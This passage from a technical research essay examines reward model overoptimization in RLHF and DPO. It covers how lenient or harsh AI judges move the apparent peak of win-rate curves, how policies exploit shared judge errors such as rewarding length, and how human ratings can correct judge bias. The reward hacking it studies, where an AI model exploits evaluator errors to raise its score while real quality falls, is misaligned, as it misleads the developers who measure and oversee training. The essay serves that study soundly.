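If the judge's agreement with people is constant, the peak stays at d = 6 but is harder to find. Between d = 6 and d = 8, the win rate falls by 4 points with human raters but by only 1.6 with the judge. Detecting the decline at the usual 95% level would take about 1,100 prompts at each stage with human raters and about 7,400 with the judge. Model verdicts are cheap, so a larger sample can solve this.

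When agreement falls, the peak of the judge's curve moves to d = 4. Random errors move every win rate closer to 50%, and more so as they become more common, so the judge's curve turns down while people still see the policy improving. A larger sample would estimate the peak more precisely but would not correct its location.

Random errors also make a degraded policy look better than it is. If people prefer a policy's responses to those of its starting point only 30% of the time, a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time, and is equally likely to err whichever response they prefer, gives the policy a 42% win rate.

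### Errors that favor the policy

To see what bias does, write the judge's score as people's score plus an error:

judge(d) = people(d) + error(d)

The human curve is level at its peak, so the slope of the judge's curve at that point equals the slope of the error. If the error is also level there, the two curves peak together. If the error is rising, the judge's curve is still rising and peaks later. If the error is falling, the judge's curve peaked earlier.

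Gao and colleagues' formulas show how far the peak can move. Setting the slope of each to zero gives

best-of-n: d = α / (2β)

reinforcement learning: d = exp(α/β − 1)

The next table applies these to invented coefficients, with α = 1 throughout. The last column assumes the developer stopped optimizing the policy where the judge's score peaks, and gives the policy's human score at that point as a share of the highest human score available.

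| Method | β, people | β, judge | People's peak | Judge's peak | Share of the best human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, lenient judge | 0.15 | 0.10 | d = 3.3 (11 nats) | d = 5 (25 nats) | 75% |
| Best-of-n, harsh judge | 0.10 | 0.15 | d = 5 (25 nats) | d = 3.3 (11 nats) | 89% |
| RL, lenient judge | 0.30 | 0.25 | d = 10.3 (106 nats) | d = 20.1 (403 nats) | 65% |
| RL, harsh judge | 0.25 | 0.30 | d = 20.1 (403 nats) | d = 10.3 (106 nats) | 86% |

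The best-of-n rows only illustrate the arithmetic, since reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The reinforcement learning rows are more worrying because the formula for their peak has β inside an exponential, so a small error in β has a large effect on the peak. Raising β by a fifth lowers the KL at the peak by 31% for best-of-n and by 74% for reinforcement learning.

A judge harsher than people shifts the peak the other way, so developers would stop too early. In these examples, stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late, because the curves climb steeply, then flatten near the top. A developer who is unsure about a judge therefore has some reason to stop before the peak of that judge's curve.

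A lenient judge can look accurate at low KL. In the third row, the judge's error is 0.05 × d log d. At 16 nats, close to the KL of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers, the error is 0.28 on a judge's score of 2.6, or about 11%. When the judge's score peaks, the error is 3.0 on a score of 5.0, or 60%. A validation study at 16 nats could easily miss the 11% error, and it would not show that the error later grows to 60%.

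In gold-model experiments, the errors that the proxy and gold model share are more likely to be lenient than harsh, because training rewards the policy for finding them. But judges can also be harsh. In the 2023 human study of DPO, GPT-4 gave all three challengers lower win rates than people did. If that harshness were constant across KL, it would lower the curve without moving its peak, but the study covered too few policies to show whether it is constant.

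Errors in β also affect advice about how to train. Gao and colleagues used their fit to estimate what developers gain by collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model in k rounds. Assuming that the coefficients stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the gold score rises by

β × d × log k

With d = 10 and four rounds, the gain from fresh human labels is 3.5 if β is 0.25 and 4.2 if β is 0.30. So a gold model that understates overoptimization also understates the value of fresh human labels.

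### DPO curves with GPT-4 as the judge

DPO policies can also get worse with more optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured this for DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same preference pairs. (Rafailov was also first author of the 2023 paper that introduced DPO.)

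They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, trying seven values of the coefficient that limits KL for each model and method. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's summaries with the dataset's human-written ones on 256 prompts, and the policy's win rate replaced the gold score.

The win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. When the KL limit was loose, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Discouraging long outputs during training changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline. A smaller experiment with a Gemma model and Anthropic's dialogue data gave similar results.

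Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore don't show which of the two describes DPO. The choice matters when extrapolating beyond the tested range, because the two formulas' peaks respond so differently to a change in β.

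GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge is unknown because the paper reports no comparison with human raters at any KL. According to its conference checklist, the work involved no human subjects. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 DPO study, which tested an older GPT-4 on only one DPO policy, so it can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo's errors grow along these curves.

Leniency is less likely here than in Gao and colleagues' set-up, because people provided the training labels. GPT-4 Turbo had no part in training, so training did not directly reward the policies for exploiting its errors. The policies could still exploit errors that it shares with the labelers, such as overrating length. If summaries get longer as KL rises and the judge gives more credit for length than people do, the judge's curve will peak at too high a KL.

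Sampling error is a smaller concern. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration only once. But the decline appears across many configurations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Their explanation for the decline suggests why a judge might be least reliable in this region. Preference data cover a tiny share of possible outputs, and the DPO loss barely constrains the policy on the rest. Their simplest example has three possible answers and two votes, one for the first answer over the second and one for the second over the first. A policy that splits its answers evenly between those two minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody rated. At high KL, a policy may put much of its probability on outputs like the third answer, and a judge validated on ordinary summaries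 has not been tested on those either.

### A decline that people saw

AlpacaFarm includes an overoptimization experiment in which Dubois and colleagues trained policies with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration at increasing strength. They used three sources of feedback: crowdworkers, their 13 noisy simulated annotators, and a single GPT-4 prompt. Each source supplied the training preferences and evaluated the resulting policies.

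With crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. The noisy simulated annotators reproduced this pattern, but with the GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising. The GPT-4 prompt also rated best-of-1024 far above PPO, whereas people preferred PPO.

The human win rate started to decline early. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n did best at about 16 samples, which is at most 1.8 nats. The steepness of the decline is less clear. The paper shows it in a graph, and the two human win rates it reports as numbers for best-of-n, 51% for 16 samples and 50.7% for 1,024, differ by less than the standard error of 1.8 points.

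The two curves that look alike may have different causes. Under human feedback, the average PPO answer shrank from 683 characters at step 40 to 496 at step 200. Under simulated feedback, it grew from 638 characters at step 20 to 863 at step 80. People and simulated annotators both tended to prefer longer answers, so shorter answers may explain part of the decline under human feedback, but not the decline under simulated feedback.

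There are two possible reasons why the GPT-4 curve never turned down. GPT-4's labels may have produced a better reward model, so the policies really did keep improving. Or the policies may have got worse in ways GPT-4 couldn't detect, since it was judging policies trained on its own preferences.

Another experiment supports the first explanation. Dubois and colleagues varied only the noise in the training labels and evaluated best-of-n with simulated annotators. Without added noise, win rates kept rising with more samples, whether the labels came from GPT-4 alone or from all 13 annotators. Flipping 17.5% of the labels didn't produce a decline either, but flipping 25% or 35% did. GPT-4 was also much more consistent than people. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of three GPT-4 verdicts only 10% of the time, while one crowdworker's verdict differed from the majority of three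 other crowdworkers 35% of the time.

People also rated one PPO policy trained on GPT-4's labels, at step 30. It beat the reference model 50% of the time, up from 44% for the starting policy, so at least the early improvement was real. But the second explanation would apply to the most heavily optimized policies trained on those labels, and people didn't rate those.

Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though their labels had no noise, so noise isn't necessary for overoptimization. This is compatible with AlpacaFarm's result because a proxy can make errors for other reasons. All of Gao and colleagues' proxies were smaller than AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, and smaller proxies overoptimize sooner. They also took best-of-n to about 10 nats, while AlpacaFarm stopped at 5.9. Even with clean labels, AlpacaFarm's policies might have declined beyond that point.

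In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained proxy reward models on a gold model's labels, either unchanged or with 25% flipped. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, and the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Single proxies overoptimized in both conditions. Combining five proxies improved the final gold score of best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, which suggests that noise had made single proxies much worse.

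In these experiments, a gold model both scores the policy and labels the proxy's training data, and noise affects the two uses differently. Constant random errors in the scores only flatten the curve. Random errors in the labels produce a worse proxy, so the policy's true quality peaks earlier. Gao and colleagues' clean labels therefore probably delay overoptimization compared with the same number of human labels, even if the gold model's scores are perfectly accurate.

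Coste and colleagues report that two cautious ways of combining five proxies eliminated overoptimization for best-of-n up to 8.4 nats, and for PPO when they added a small KL penalty. One method uses the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a penalty when the proxies disagree. Both can prevent a policy from exploiting an error that only some of the proxies make, but not one that all five learned from the gold model's labels. People's ratings could therefore still fall even if the gold curve no longer turns down.

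### Correcting a curve with human ratings

Researchers don't have to choose between cheap model verdicts and expensive human ones. They can run the judge on every prompt, have people rate a random subset, and use the subset to estimate the judge's bias. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form,

corrected win rate = judge on all pairs + (people on the subset − judge on the subset)

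Suppose a judge prefers the trained policy on 62% of 10,000 pairs. On the 400 pairs that people also rated, the judge prefers it 61% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the policy's win rate by about 9 points, and the corrected win rate is 0.62 + (0.52 − 0.61) = 0.53.

The correction removes the bias on average, however poor the judge is, as long as the subset is random. How much precision it adds to the human ratings depends on pairwise agreement. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs in this example, the corrected figure is nearly as precise as 1,000 human ratings. At 75% agreement, which is typical of the validation studies in earlier sections, it is no more precise than the 400 human ratings alone. A refined version, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when agreement is low, is as precise as about 530 human ratings at 75%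 agreement.

Measuring the bias once, early in training, and applying the same correction to the rest of the curve can't help find the peak, because subtracting 9 points from every win rate lowers the whole curve without changing where it peaks.

Estimating a trend from early measurements is better but still unreliable. In the lenient best-of-n example, the judge's error is 0.05d², so it is 0.05 at 1 nat and 0.20 at 4 nats. A straight line in d through those two points predicts an error of 0.65 at d = 5. The actual error there is 1.25, so subtracting the predicted error would still leave the peak too late. A researcher who knew that the error grew with d² could predict it correctly, but early measurements can't guarantee that the error will keep following any formula, because the policy may raise its judge score at 30 nats in a way that it never did at 4.

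Most gold models get an even more limited check. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in place of human evaluation of DPO-type policies. The model reached 75.2% accuracy on validation data from the same two preference datasets it was trained on, which the researchers describe as a high correlation with human preferences. If it were that accurate on the trained policies' outputs and its errors favored neither side, measured leads would be about half their true size. If all its errors favored the policy, it would overstate the win rate by about 25 points. The validation figure doesn't show which case holds, and the model could also be less accurate on the policies' outputs.

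The gold evaluator in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* matched Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but the trained policies' stories were very different. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the checkpoint with the highest gold score began with the same line. A correction based on human-written stories would not reflect how readers react to such outputs.

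In that study, a second judge disagreed with the gold evaluator about the size of the differences between policies. The gold evaluator rated policies trained with judges that answered immediately above policies trained with judges that reasoned first, comparing each policy at its peak. The lead was 135 Elo points with one size of training judge and 269 with another, equivalent to win rates of 69% and 82%. The second judge, a larger Qwen model, compared outputs from the same checkpoints and preferred the policies trained with immediate-answer judges on 17 of 40 prompts (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), respectively. These samples are small, and the Elo leads are uncertain too, partly because the gold evaluator's own scores determined which checkpoints counted as peaks. The comparison can't show which judge agrees more with human raters.

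A proper correction needs human ratings at several KL values, including some beyond the point where the judge's scores appear to peak. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers rated one policy on 805 instructions for $242 in 2023, so rating six stages of a single training run would have cost about $1,450. With that many ratings per stage, researchers could detect a fall of about 5 points in the win rate between two stages. Repeating this for every proxy size, dataset size and method in a scaling study would cost far more, but researchers could check a few of the curves to see whether human ratings peak where the gold scores do.
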